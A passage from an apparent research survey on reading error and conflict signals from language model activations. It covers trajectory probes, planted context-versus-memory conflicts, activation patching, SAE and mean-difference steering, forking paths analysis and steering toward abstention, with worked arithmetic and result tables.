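Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, did test whether the path predicts errors. Instead of using a lens, they recorded the vector m_ℓ that each layer's feed-forward step adds at the last token of the prompt. The running total after ℓ layers is

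s_ℓ = m₁ + m₂ + … + m_ℓ

Eleven features describe this path at every layer. They include how large each update is, how far it turns from the previous one, and how closely it points toward the final total. Two of them are especially relevant to conflict:

alignment = cos(m_ℓ, s_ℓ₋₁)

coherence = ‖s_ℓ‖ / (‖m₁‖ + … + ‖m_ℓ‖)

Alignment is negative if an update opposes the running total. Coherence is 1 for a straight path and close to 0 if the updates cancel out. For example, if three updates have length 1, and the first two point the same way and the third points the opposite way, the third has an alignment of −1 and the coherence is 1/3. Two of the eleven features are numerically identical, and in another pair one feature equals 1 minus the other, so a linear probe has nine distinct features to use.

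The probe combined these features with softmax confidence to predict errors. Eusebi and colleagues tested it on nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and five datasets of 10,000 four-option questions, training a separate probe for each combination. They measured performance by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. The AURC ranks answers by confidence and averages the error rates among the top one, the top two and so on. If the third of four ranked answers is wrong, the rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.146. Moving the error to last place lowers it to 0.063. The values below are multiplied by 100.

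| Model and dataset | Softmax confidence | Path features alone | Path features and softmax confidence | Probe on all hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 50.51 | 30.22 | 28.68 | 29.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 26.47 | 25.62 | 22.65 | 24.64 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU | 11.09 | 11.54 | 10.86 | 10.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HaluSum | 42.19 | 21.77 | 21.13 | 13.02 |

The full probe beat softmax confidence in 41 of the 45 combinations, and the path features alone did so in 35. The largest gain, 21.83 points, was for Llama-3.2-3B in a case where softmax confidence had an unusually poor AURC of 50.51. A random ranking has an AURC equal to the error rate, so that score is worse than random unless the model got more than half of the questions wrong. On HaluSum, a test about document summaries, the probe on all hidden states did better than the path features for all nine models, so the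 path omits much of the available information.

Comparing answers with similar softmax confidence is more relevant to confident errors. In nearly every confidence band, the probe separated right from wrong answers better than softmax confidence did, and on four of the five datasets its largest gains were at medium and high confidence. Softmax confidence is bound to do poorly within a narrow band, but the probe's success there means that the path contains information missing from the top probability.

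It is less clear that this information concerns conflict. Eusebi and colleagues describe the typical HaluSum error as an early commitment followed by a large late update that opposes the running total. Their coefficients for Qwen2.5-14B are consistent with the late update, but they also associate alignment with the endpoint around the middle of the network with correct answers, which is hard to reconcile with early commitment causing errors. An update that opposes the running total may also remove information the model no longer needs, without supporting a rival answer. Errors on CosmosQA, a reading test, followed a different pattern. Probes tested on a dataset left out of training beat softmax confidence in only some cases.

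### What could reconcile the results

Averaging over questions can hide switches in which answer is most probable. Suppose the chosen answer has probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9 at three successive layers on half of the questions, and 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 on the other half. The leading answer changes on every question, but the average probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, a flat stretch followed by an abrupt rise, much like the curves that Kim and colleagues found. Prediction depth avoids this problem because it describes single questions, but it records only the last switch and not how many came before. A more direct test would be to count the switches on each of Kim and colleagues' questions and compare the counts for right and wrong answers.

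Averages can still show answers competing if the errors have a common cause. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) grouped 144 errors in which a model that reads images preferred long wrong options to a short right one. All options started near 0.25. In layers 20 to 28, each long option rose to an average of 0.31 while the right answer fell to 0.10. This curve cannot be used to flag an error on a new question, though, because tracking the right answer requires knowing it.

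A lens can also miss a rival answer because it detects only what the unembedding matrix can translate into tokens. In three models that *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) tested on misleading combinations of media, the logit lens found almost no signal at any layer, while trained linear probes decoded the misleading signal with 83–99% accuracy. A tuned lens may recover some of this signal, but its correction is trained to predict the final output, so if later layers usually suppress a certain kind of rival, the correction may learn to leave it out too. Kim and colleagues used the tuned lens, while Zhang and colleagues used a form of the logit lens, which could explain part of the difference between their findings.

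A trained classifier can combine differences that are too small to notice in a plot. If 20 independent features each differed between right and wrong answers by 0.3 standard deviations, each would have an AUROC of only 0.58, but the best combination would reach 0.83. Features from neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real benefit is smaller.

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, used lens readings to predict whether a model's TriviaQA answer was right. They trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on features from every layer, including the entropy of the provisional answer and the rank of the token the model finally produced. Its accuracy was 73–78% across six models. With Llama-2-13B it reached 78%, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common outcome, but with Gemma-2-9B it reached 77%, compared with 74%. The logit lens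 and the tuned lens did about equally well on the three models for which the paper reports both. Liu and colleagues compared the classifier with the models' stated confidence but not with softmax confidence, so it is unclear how much the earlier layers add to the final probabilities.

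## Conflicts set up by the experimenter

Researchers can create a conflict by writing a prompt in which two sources support different answers, and compare it with a matched prompt in which the sources agree. This way they know which answers are competing, whereas high entropy shows only that the model is uncertain.

| Conflict | Clean prompt | Conflicting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Document and memory | The passage supports the answer the model remembers | The passage gives another answer |
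| Two documents | Both give the same answer | Each gives a different answer |
| Description and code | The comment says "even" and the code tests for even numbers | One of the two changes to "odd" |
| Word and ink | "Red" in red letters | "Red" in blue letters |

Both prompts ask the same question, so subject and question type stay constant, unlike in Harshavardhan's two groups. The experimenter also knows the rival answer, which makes errors more informative. If the conflict causes the errors, the wrong answers should match the rival answer rather than vary widely.

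One weakness of this design is that a conflicting prompt may be longer or read more oddly than the clean one. Another is that contradictory input may not cause a conflict inside the model. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* therefore separates "objective conflict", a contradiction between sources, from "effective conflict", a reasoning step at which the model relies on incompatible facts. Three models that reason in writing about images produced about 7,500 responses to prompts with an objective conflict. An automated annotator found effective conflict in 78–90% of the responses, depending on the model, but in only 4–7% of the tokens.

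### Misleading cues and predictable errors

*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) uses 45 short Python functions, each written in three versions. In the first version, the names and comments match what the code does. The second changes a word, for example from "even" to "odd", and the third changes the code instead, for example from 0 to 1. Each replacement has the same number of tokens as the original.

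Four models with seven or eight billion parameters had to predict what each function returns. They were right on 73–89% of the matching versions, and the conflicts lowered this by an average of 39.7 percentage points. For some models, up to 49% of responses to conflicting versions gave the output that the misleading wording implied. The drop in accuracy is probably somewhat inflated, because the set includes only functions that produced a conflict in at least one of the four models.

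The models also wrote tests for the functions, and the share of correct tests fell by 18.5 to 43.9 percentage points. Up to 15% of the tests used inputs for which the wording and the code imply the same result, so these tests pass without revealing the contradiction.

These results establish that planted conflicts cause errors, but a model could follow a false comment without any internal contest. To trace the conflict inside the models, Abdelsalam and colleagues used activation patching. They ran a model on both versions of a function, copied the residual stream at one token and layer from the source run into the destination run, and measured how far the logit margin m between the two candidate outputs moved:

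recovery = (m_patched − m_destination) / (m_source − m_destination)

If the margin is 2 in the source run, −2 in the destination run and 0 after patching, the recovery is 0.5.

Median recovery was 1.01 at the changed token, typically around layer 2, and 1.00 at the last token, around layers 23 to 26. Both results are nearly guaranteed. In the earliest layers the two runs differ almost only at the changed token, so copying it effectively swaps the prompts, and in the final layers the last token's vector determines the output. The tokens in between are more informative. Typically only one of them had a recovery above 0.3, and these tokens had their largest effect around layers 10 and 11, with a median recovery of 0.52. Information about the conflict therefore passes through a few identifiable places in the middle of the network.

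*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) tested 13 models on a version of the Stroop task from psychology, in which people name the ink color of a word that spells a different color. Each image contained two color words, and the models had to name both ink colors. People do better on a conflicting word if the previous one also conflicted, and 12 of the 13 models showed the same pattern.

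In InternVL 3.5 4B, Hu found a group of features in layers 24 and 25 that were more active on a second word that conflicted with its ink if the first word had also conflicted. Setting these features to zero raised the error rate on conflicting second words from 17.5% to 59.2% when the first word had matched its ink, and from 2.5% to 20.8% when it had not. The error rate on matching second words hardly changed.

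The features may help the model resolve conflict, in which case removing them to make the model more decisive would be a mistake. But removing them may instead damage color naming in general. Such damage would show up mainly on conflicting words, because a model that merely reads the word still names the ink color correctly when the two match. The features are active in many unrelated contexts, and without them the model sometimes answered "ink" instead of a color, which also suggests broader damage. Removing an equally active group of unrelated features would have been a useful control.

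### Reading a conflict from the activations

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, tested whether a linear probe can detect that a passage contradicts a model's memory. They gave Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B questions from NQ-Swap, a dataset in which the answer in each passage has been replaced with a different one. The probe used activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. Its AUROC rose from the first layer to the middle of the network and then declined.

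A passage with a substituted name may read oddly, so the probe could be detecting strange text. A later result suggests that the probe tracks how strongly the contradictory passage influences the model, rather than the model's indecision. When Zhao and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B toward its memory, the conflict became harder for the probe to detect, and when they steered the model toward the passage, it became easier. If the probe measured indecision, steering toward either side should have weakened the signal.

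*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* applied linear probes throughout the written reasoning. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.99 when each annotated stretch of text was scored by its highest-scoring token. Classifying single tokens was harder, and in one reported breakdown the probe missed 46.6% of those labelled as conflicting. The labels came from the reasoning text, so a high AUROC may partly reflect contradictions that a reader could see in that text.

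A model can also choose between two documents without mentioning that they disagree. *Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026) studied this in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model. Assefa and Cho computed a difference-of-means direction between responses that used the second document and responses that used the first. On new questions, an activation's position along this direction identified the chosen document with an AUROC of 0.994. The result held when they swapped the documents, so the direction does not just encode which document came first.

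The direction is of limited use as a warning because it mostly identifies a choice that the model is already expressing. Assefa and Cho averaged their readings over the tokens in which the model states its answer, and readings at the end of the prompt were much weaker. They also checked whether the signal depends on conflict, and found that a small set of neurons that write to this direction contributed more when the documents contradicted each other than when they agreed or when there was only one.

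Even when the prompt asked the model to report any disagreement, it did so in only 35.3% of 1,500 responses, and in 22.4% it reported the disagreement without choosing a side. For example, when one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and another dated it to 1989, the model answered only "1989". It was harder to predict from the model's activations whether it would mention a conflict (AUROC 0.767), and the best signal was in a later layer, just before the response began.

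Assefa and Cho then steered the model on 109 questions where it had ignored the request and did not know either answer from memory. Adding the disclosure direction made it mention the conflict on 29 of them, and adding a second direction against choosing a side raised this to 46. Making the model mention the conflict may help a user more than making it choose the other document.

To flag errors, however, a system needs evidence about which source is reliable as well as an accurate conflict detector. A document that contradicts the model's memory may be more up to date, in which case following it would be correct.

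### Steering the choice of source

Zhao and colleagues developed a steering method called SpARE, which edits selected SAE features. They collected two groups of conflicting prompts, one on which the model had followed the passage and one on which it had followed its memory. They selected the features whose activations carried the most information about which of the two the model followed, and stored each feature's average activation from the group with the higher average.

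To steer toward memory, SpARE compares each selected feature's current activation fᵢ with its stored value, which is cᵢ for features linked to the passage and mᵢ for features linked to memory:

rᵢ = min(fᵢ, cᵢ)

aᵢ = max(mᵢ − fᵢ, 0)

h′ = h + αD(a − r)

Here h is the hidden state, D holds the SAE's feature directions and α sets the strength of the edit. Unlike a steering vector, the edit depends on the prompt, because it uses each feature's current activation. For example, a passage feature with a stored value of 3 and a current activation of 2 loses 2, while a memory feature with a stored value of 4 and a current activation of 1 gains 3.

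*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single fixed direction instead. The clean prompt is the question alone, and the conflicting prompt adds a false passage before it. The steering vector is the mean last-token activation on clean prompts minus the mean on conflicting prompts, taken at the layer where the two means point in the most different directions. Adding the vector pushes the model toward answering from memory, and subtracting it pushes the model toward answering from the passage.

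The table gives the percentage of NQ-Swap questions on which each model gave the intended answer, before and after steering:

| Method and model | Toward memory | Toward the passage |
|---|---|---|
| SpARE, Llama-3-8B | 26.6 → 47.5 | 42.7 → 77.7 |
| SpARE, Gemma-2-9B | 26.3 → 44.1 | 46.0 → 73.8 |
| One direction, Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7 → 56.8 | 49.4 → 55.5 |
| One direction, Gemma-2-9B | 32.8 → 80.9 | 52.6 → 65.4 |
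| One direction, Qwen3-8B | 46.5 → 54.6 | 36.7 → 56.0 |
| One direction, Mistral-7B | 42.2 → 59.0 | 45.8 → 60.2 |

The two studies select questions and score answers differently, so their rows are not directly comparable. When Lou and colleagues ran SpARE in their own setup, it performed about as well as the single direction on Llama and Gemma.

This seems to contradict an earlier result, in which the model's choices hardly changed when Zhao and colleagues applied their stored feature values without adjusting them to each prompt. That failure probably comes from how they built the fixed edit, which used only the selected SAE features, while Lou and colleagues used the whole difference between the averages. A conventional steering vector also had some effect in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, raising memory answers on Llama-3-8B from 26.6% to 37.9%.

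Another of their tests shows that a high flip rate does not imply targeted success. When they removed the features of the unwanted source without adding those of the intended one, no answer exactly matched either source. Every answer that had matched a source changed, but none became the intended answer.

Lou and colleagues' direction is only partly specific to conflict. Their clean prompts contain no passage, so the direction could represent the presence of a passage rather than conflict. To test this, they built another direction from prompts with irrelevant passages. Across four datasets, the new direction produced 48–82% of the original's gain in answers from memory. When used to steer toward the passage, it produced at most 65% of the original's gain, and on one dataset it had the opposite of the intended effect. Much of the original direction's effect therefore seems to come from a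 general tendency to use or ignore supplied text.

Steering also lowers accuracy when there is no conflict. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered perfectly without a passage, accuracy fell to 81–98% with steering toward memory and to 86–92% with steering toward context.

Assefa and Cho found that a direction can accurately identify which document a model used without giving strong control over that choice. In Qwen, steering toward the second document changed 41 of the 97 answers that had used the first, and only one answer switched from the second to the first. Random directions had almost no effect. In Gemma 3 1B, a similar direction identified the chosen document with an AUROC of 0.98, but steering along it changed the source in only 28 of 960 cases, compared with 2 for a random direction.

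Studies differ on which source models are easier to steer toward. SpARE moved models more readily toward the passage, while the single direction moved Gemma much further toward memory. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* reports that steering worked better toward the source its benchmark treats as reliable than toward the opposing one. It attributes this to a stable preference for some sources over others, which the models learned in training.

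### Transfer to other conflicts

If one direction controls the choice between context and memory in general, it should work on conflicts unlike those used to find it. Lou and colleagues took their NQ-Swap direction for Llama-3.1-8B and applied it to four other datasets without recomputing it:

| Dataset | Toward memory (%) | Toward the context (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict (invented passages) | 15.8 → 83.9 | 81.4 → 90.8 |
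| MacNoise (altered search results) | 46.2 → 60.0 | 27.0 → 34.1 |
| MemoTrap (familiar phrases with a new ending) | 66.7 → 75.4 | 30.0 → 53.3 |
| CounterFact (edited facts) | 35.7 → 38.9 | 60.0 → 60.7 |

Transfer is excellent on ParaConflict but almost absent on CounterFact. Percentages can also overstate the effect of steering if it makes some outputs invalid. In a separate test of steering strength on CounterFact, memory answers rose from 36.1% to 48.1% of valid outputs, but the number of valid outputs fell from 2,160 to 1,565, so the number of memory answers fell from about 780 to about 753.

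The direction also improved performance on tasks with retrieved documents, long conversations and explicit instructions, though usually by only a few points. Llama's largest gain, from 62% to 82%, was on a test that rewards the model for following deliberately false documents. *TASK Memory* (2026) argues against pushing the model toward its context on every query, because a stored note can be relevant to one query and irrelevant to the next. It proposes deciding for each note and query whether to strengthen or restrain the note's influence.

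Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, found much weaker transfer with a stricter test. They changed only the stated authority of a false claim, from "an unverified rumor that the grass is purple" to "definitely purple". They computed an authority direction from prompts where context and memory agreed, so the direction could not encode the conflict. When they added it at four times its natural length, Qwen2.5-7B followed a low-authority claim in 76% of answers, up from 14%.

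Shih and colleagues used the same kind of test as Che and Li to find out whether the models normally use this direction. They swapped the natural values along it between high-authority and low-authority prompts at eight layers. The swap reduced the difference between the two conditions by 68% in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. A swap that transferred the whole effect of authority would have reversed the difference, a reduction of 200%, so even in Qwen these values account for only about a third of the effect.

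A direction learned from questions about colors closed 9% of the gap on questions about materials, compared with 57% for a direction learned from materials. A direction transferred between questions about states and questions about countries distinguished high from low authority almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.995), but swapping values along it at any single layer changed the choice of source by less than 4 percentage points.

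The two studies are compatible, since a large change along a direction may work even on tasks where the model makes little use of that direction. Lou and colleagues often added more than the full difference between the two kinds of prompt, while Shih and colleagues' transfer tests moved values only within their natural range. The roles of the model's components are not fixed either. *Memory vs. Context?* describes work by Li, Chen and Tong (2025) in which attention heads that favored the context and heads that favored memory could switch roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict.

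### Rivals without a source label

Planted conflicts thus support a limited version of the first claim. They cause errors, and researchers can detect them in the activations, but detection alone does not show which answer is wrong. Planted conflicts count against the second claim, because steering along one direction often changes which source a model follows, although many answers do not change as intended.

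Both results rely on a label that means the same thing on every question. Let dᵢ be the difference between a model's activations when it follows the document and when it follows its memory on question i. This can be written as

dᵢ = g + eᵢ

where g is the part that all questions share and eᵢ is specific to the question. Averaging over many questions cancels most of the eᵢ and leaves g, which serves as the steering vector.

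When both answers come from memory, such as Q and X for the missing letter, no source label distinguishes them. Neither Q nor X corresponds to Hartford or New Haven in the question about Connecticut. If researchers subtract one answer from the other in an arbitrary order, the differences have random signs and their average tends toward zero. Labelling the answers as right and wrong would make the signs consistent, but this requires an answer key and produces a direction for correctness rather than for a source.

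Pham and colleagues compared a model trained on contradictory biographies with one trained on consistent ones. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the entropy of the provisional answers fell in both models until layer 40, then rose in the model trained on contradictory biographies. A detector in the middle layers, where Zhao and colleagues found the clearest signal, might therefore read the activations before such a conflict appears.

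Pham and colleagues also looked for components that handle every conflict. In Qwen3-4B, they chose 30 attention heads separately for each question and replaced their outputs with those from the consistently trained model. This produced the intended answer in 92% of cases about invented people and 35% of cases about real-world facts. When they used the same 24 heads throughout, each of which mattered on at least half of the questions, the rates were 52% and 14%. The heads that work best seem to depend on which two facts are competing, though the search was coarse and may have missed a shared mechanism.

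## Steering a model that has not settled on an answer

A model that is almost evenly split between two answers is probably easier to steer, as long as the steering direction favors one answer over the other, because a small change in their scores can reverse their order. This may hold even if different conflicts depend on different components.

### How strong a push must be

Suppose answer A leads answer B by g logits. Each answer has an output direction, which is its column in the unembedding matrix (u_A for A and u_B for B). If an experimenter adds a steering vector w with strength a just before the output, and we ignore the final rescaling, the gap becomes

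g′ = g − ak, where k = w · (u_B − u_A)

The number k is the projection of the steering vector onto the difference between the two output directions. It measures how much each unit of strength raises B's logit relative to A's. B's logit exceeds A's once the strength a is greater than g/k, where g is A's lead before steering. The table assumes that A and B are the only possible answers.

| Gap g | Projection k | Strength needed to flip the answer | B's probability before and after a push of strength 1 |
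|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 → 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.05 → 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.45 → 0.45 |
| 0.2 | −0.5 | Impossible | 0.45 → 0.33 |

With a projection of 0.5, steering closes a gap of 0.2 at strength 0.4 and a gap of 3 at strength 6. But strong steering does not close even a small gap if the vector barely separates the competing answers, and a vector with a negative projection widens A's lead.

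Pushing a model's activations in most directions barely favors one of two given answers over the other. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so a random unit vector's projection onto the direction that best separates the answers is typically only about 1/√2,304, or 1/48. A small random push should therefore mainly change answers that were already nearly tied, which may be what happened in Harshavardhan's flip-rate experiment.

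*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar rule for any number of answers in a simplified model of a network:

p′(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(aM(z))

Here p(z) is a token's original probability, and M(z) is its average log-probability in contexts that express the target concept minus its average in contexts that do not. Steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor that depends on M, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If answers Q and X have the same M, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same at every steering strength. A third answer with a higher M, such as "I don't know", can still become more likely than both.

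Experiments support a constant shift in the logits, at least for simple questions. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements, many of them typical of a narcissist or another personality type. They included up to 128 example answers in the prompt and also steered the model with a difference-of-means vector. In their theory, the examples and the steering each add a term to the log-odds of the answer that fits the personality, and the steering term does not depend on the prompt. The theory's predictions for steering strengths not used to fit it had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. These probabilities followed an S-shaped curve and changed fastest near 0.5, where the two answers are about equally likely.

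Yes-or-no questions are a favorable case for this theory because the experimenter knows both possible answers in advance and each is a single token. For other questions, the effective projection of a vector added in the middle of the network may vary between inputs, which can make steering fail for reasons unrelated to how evenly matched the candidate answers are.

### Before and after the model commits

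A model that writes out its reasoning may start undecided and commit to an answer partway through. Softmax confidence at the final answer cannot show this, because the preceding text usually makes that answer almost certain. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to measure how uncertain the final answer is at every earlier token.

Their method, forking paths analysis, starts with a single response, called the base path. At each position in it, the researchers list the other tokens that the model could plausibly have written there. They cut the text at that point, insert each candidate, and have the model complete the response many times. A second model extracts the final answers. The outcome distribution at position t is then

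oₜ = Σ p(w) · oₜ,w, over the candidate tokens w

where p(w) is the probability of writing w at that point and oₜ,w is the distribution of final answers if the model does so.

Bigelow and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked to name the British head of state and begins by stating the current year. Suppose it writes "2024" with probability 0.7 and "2021" with probability 0.3. If 90% of completions after "2024" name King Charles, compared with 20% after "2021", his probability in the outcome distribution is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Once the model has written "2024", his probability rises to about 0.9.

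To find such jumps automatically, the researchers measure how far each outcome distribution is from the first one, fit straight-line segments to these distances, and test whether adding a sudden break improves the fit. They found many breaks in responses from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, across seven tasks. On one question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, when the distribution abruptly shifted to a wrong answer, Mia Sara.

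Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, combined this analysis with steering in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For each question, they collected 500 responses that ended in a chosen answer and 500 that ended in any other, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. They added the resulting vector at one token of the base path and at every token the model wrote after it, generating ten responses from each starting position. They measured steering success as the share of these ten responses that ended in the chosen answer, minus that answer's share without steering.

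In the main example, a bookseller makes a 10% profit by selling a book for 27.50, and the model has to find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The book cost 25, so the right answer is a 3% profit. The model wrote "loss" as its 114th token and went on to answer "3% loss". Steering toward the right answer worked fairly often before that word and almost never after it.

Across the token positions in this example, steering success correlated with the right answer's probability before steering (0.57, both measured on a logarithmic scale). The average correlation over four questions was 0.64. Zur and colleagues conclude that models are most steerable when they are least certain about the outcome.

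Their data support a somewhat different conclusion, because they measured how available one answer was and not how uncertain the model was overall. If steering adds one logit to the chosen answer relative to all the others, the arithmetic gives:

| Probability without steering | With steering | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
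| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

For unlikely answers, the gain in probability is roughly proportional to the starting probability. The same push at every token would therefore produce a positive correlation on a logarithmic scale, even if the model were no easier to influence when undecided. Higher entropy can also go with a smaller gain. Entropy is higher with ten equally likely answers than with two, but the chosen answer gains only 0.13 with ten, compared with 0.23 with two.

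The evidence also comes from only four questions, because forking paths analysis can require millions of tokens for a single response. Zur and colleagues chose questions on which the model's most common answer appeared in four to six of ten samples, which excludes questions it was sure about from the start. Neighbouring positions in a response are not independent observations, so a single drop, such as the one at "loss", could account for much of a correlation. After that word, steering also has to overcome a statement already in the text.

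Still, steering often led the model to the right answer. To do this, the researchers had to know that answer in advance, build a separate vector for each question, and have hundreds of responses that already ended in that answer. The method can raise the probability of an answer the model sometimes gives, but it cannot identify the right answer or produce one the model never gives.

Zur and colleagues also trained linear probes on ten questions to predict the outcome distribution from Llama's activations at a single token. At layer 8, the prediction error was 0.11, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Probes using Gemma-2-2B's activations on the same text had an error of 0.19, while always predicting the most common outcome gave 0.85. Most of the information about the outcome is therefore in the written reasoning, though Llama's own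 activations seem to contain some more. The probes were tested on new token positions from the same questions, so the results may overstate how well such a probe would work on other questions.

### Turning errors into abstentions

Sadeghi and Becker tested a more general direction on 4,000 PopQA questions, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Their prompt let the models answer "I don't know". Besides uncertain and confident errors, they identified errors with a reachable right answer, where the model's main answer was wrong but at least one of five further samples was right.

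Sadeghi and Becker computed the direction for "unknown" by averaging the hidden states before a model responded to questions it never answered correctly in six attempts, and subtracting the average for questions it answered correctly at least once. The models abstained on most of the questions they never answered correctly (68–92%, depending on the model), so the direction largely represents the difference between abstaining and answering correctly. They computed the direction on one half of the questions and applied it to the other half.

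They compared it with a random direction that had an equal side effect, measured by how much steering changed next-token probabilities on 200 unrelated sentences. The first four rows of the table give the change in the share of questions on which the model abstained, in percentage points:

| Group and direction | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors, "unknown" | +44 | +30 | +18 |
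| Uncertain errors, random | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Confident errors, "unknown" | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Right answers, "unknown" | +7 | +3 | +1 |
| Reachable errors made right, "unknown" | 11% | 3% | 3% |
| Reachable errors made right, random | 6% | 6% | 9% |

Steering toward "unknown" turns many uncertain errors into abstentions but rarely corrects an error, even when a right answer is reachable. Across the three models, which had 71, 33 and 35 reachable errors, the "unknown" direction corrected about ten and random directions about nine. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this result to nearly tied answers.

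A smaller logit gap could explain why errors are easier to turn into abstentions when the model is uncertain. Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 0.05 on two questions, and the leading wrong answer has a probability of 0.25 on the first and 0.90 on the second. The wrong answer then leads by 1.6 logits (ln 5) on the first question and 2.9 logits (ln 18) on the second. Steering that raises "I don't know" by 2 logits relative to the wrong answer would make it the more likely response on the first question but not on the second.

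Part of the contrast also follows from how the groups are defined. For some uncertain errors, the samples that do not repeat the wrong answer may be abstentions, which would mean that the model often says "I don't know" even without steering. Sadeghi and Becker do not separate these errors from those where the samples name several different people or places. The uncertain group also includes some errors with reachable answers, because a right answer that the model gives with a probability of 0.05 will be absent from all five samples about 77% of the time.

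Steering affects confident errors and right answers similarly. At the strength in the table, Llama abandons right answers slightly more often than confident errors. At four times that strength, abstention rises by 40 points on confident errors and by 33 points on right answers. Steering along this direction can therefore reduce hasty guessing, but it can't single out false answers that the model gives with confidence.

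The percentages also don't show that the groups differ in size. In Llama, steering removes about 80 uncertain errors and 13 confident ones but loses 63 right answers. In Gemma, it removes about 60 uncertain errors and 12 confident ones and loses only five right answers. Whether steering is worthwhile depends on the model and on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### Steering only the doubtful answers

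One way to protect right answers is to steer only on questions that look risky. Sadeghi and Becker tried this with a linear probe, which flagged a question if its score exceeded that of about 90% of the questions the model answered correctly. They also tried output entropy with the same kind of cutoff. In each cell below, the first number is the gain in abstention on uncertain errors and the second is the loss of right answers, both in percentage points:

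| Method | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer every question | 44.4 / 7.5 | 30.1 / 3.0 | 18.3 / 0.8 |
| Steer if the probe flags it | 28.9 / 2.5 | 25.2 / 0.8 | 17.4 / 0.6 |
| Steer if entropy is high | 40.0 / 3.4 | 22.8 / 1.3 | 18.0 / 0.6 |
| Steer every question, but more weakly | 24.9 / 2.5 | 12.2 / 0.8 | 15.0 / 0.6 |

The weaker push in the last row loses as many right answers as the probe method but gains fewer abstentions in all three models, so selecting questions is better than steering more weakly. Entropy did better than the probe in Llama and worse in Qwen. Sadeghi and Becker required in advance that a method keep at least 80% of the gain in abstentions while cutting the loss of right answers by at least half. The probe met this standard only in Qwen, and entropy met it only in Llama. Gemma lost so few right answers to begin with that a single question could have changed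 its result.

Entropy was also better than the probe at separating uncertain errors from confident ones, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87 compared with 0.59 to 0.71. This is unsurprising, since the groups are defined using how much the output varies. Over all questions, the probe beat entropy at judging whether any right answer was reachable by 0.15 in Llama and 0.11 in Gemma, and equalled it in Qwen.

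### The best detector is rarely the best steering direction

It is tempting to use a good probe as the steering vector too. Sadeghi and Becker tested this with a series of directions:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹v

Here v is the difference between the average hidden states of two classes, such as true and false answers, Σ is the covariance within each class, and I is the identity matrix. The covariance describes how far the members of a class spread around their average and which coordinates vary together. When λ is very large, w_λ points along v, the usual steering vector. As λ shrinks, the formula adjusts more for the spread within each class, which helps to separate the classes.

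Detection and steering call for different directions because a detector can use information unrelated to the concept. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state records truth plus the length of the question, and a second records length alone. Subtracting the second from the first leaves truth alone, so the ideal probe gives weight to both. But true and false answers differ on average only in the first coordinate. Lowering the second would raise the probe's score without making the model more truthful. If the overall covariance matrix of the hidden states is invertible, multiplying the ideal probe by it gives a vector parallel to v, the difference between the mean hidden states for true and false answers.

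Sadeghi and Becker measured both probing and steering for truthfulness and for the sentiment of reviews of restaurants and other businesses, comparing steering effects at equal side effects. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while v reached only 0.60 to 0.89 as a probe. The best steering directions were always closer to v. The best truthfulness probe changed the margin between true and false answers only 21–64% as much as v did. The separation between the best probes and the best steering directions also appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer.

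The clearest example is Gemma, whose v for truthfulness was barely better than chance as a probe (AUROC 0.596) but moved the answer margin by 0.56 nats. The margin moved by 0.33 nats in Llama and 0.60 in Qwen. By the arithmetic above, an average shift of this size can correct only questions on which the right answer is already close behind the wrong one. Sadeghi and Becker report the change in margin but not how many answers changed.

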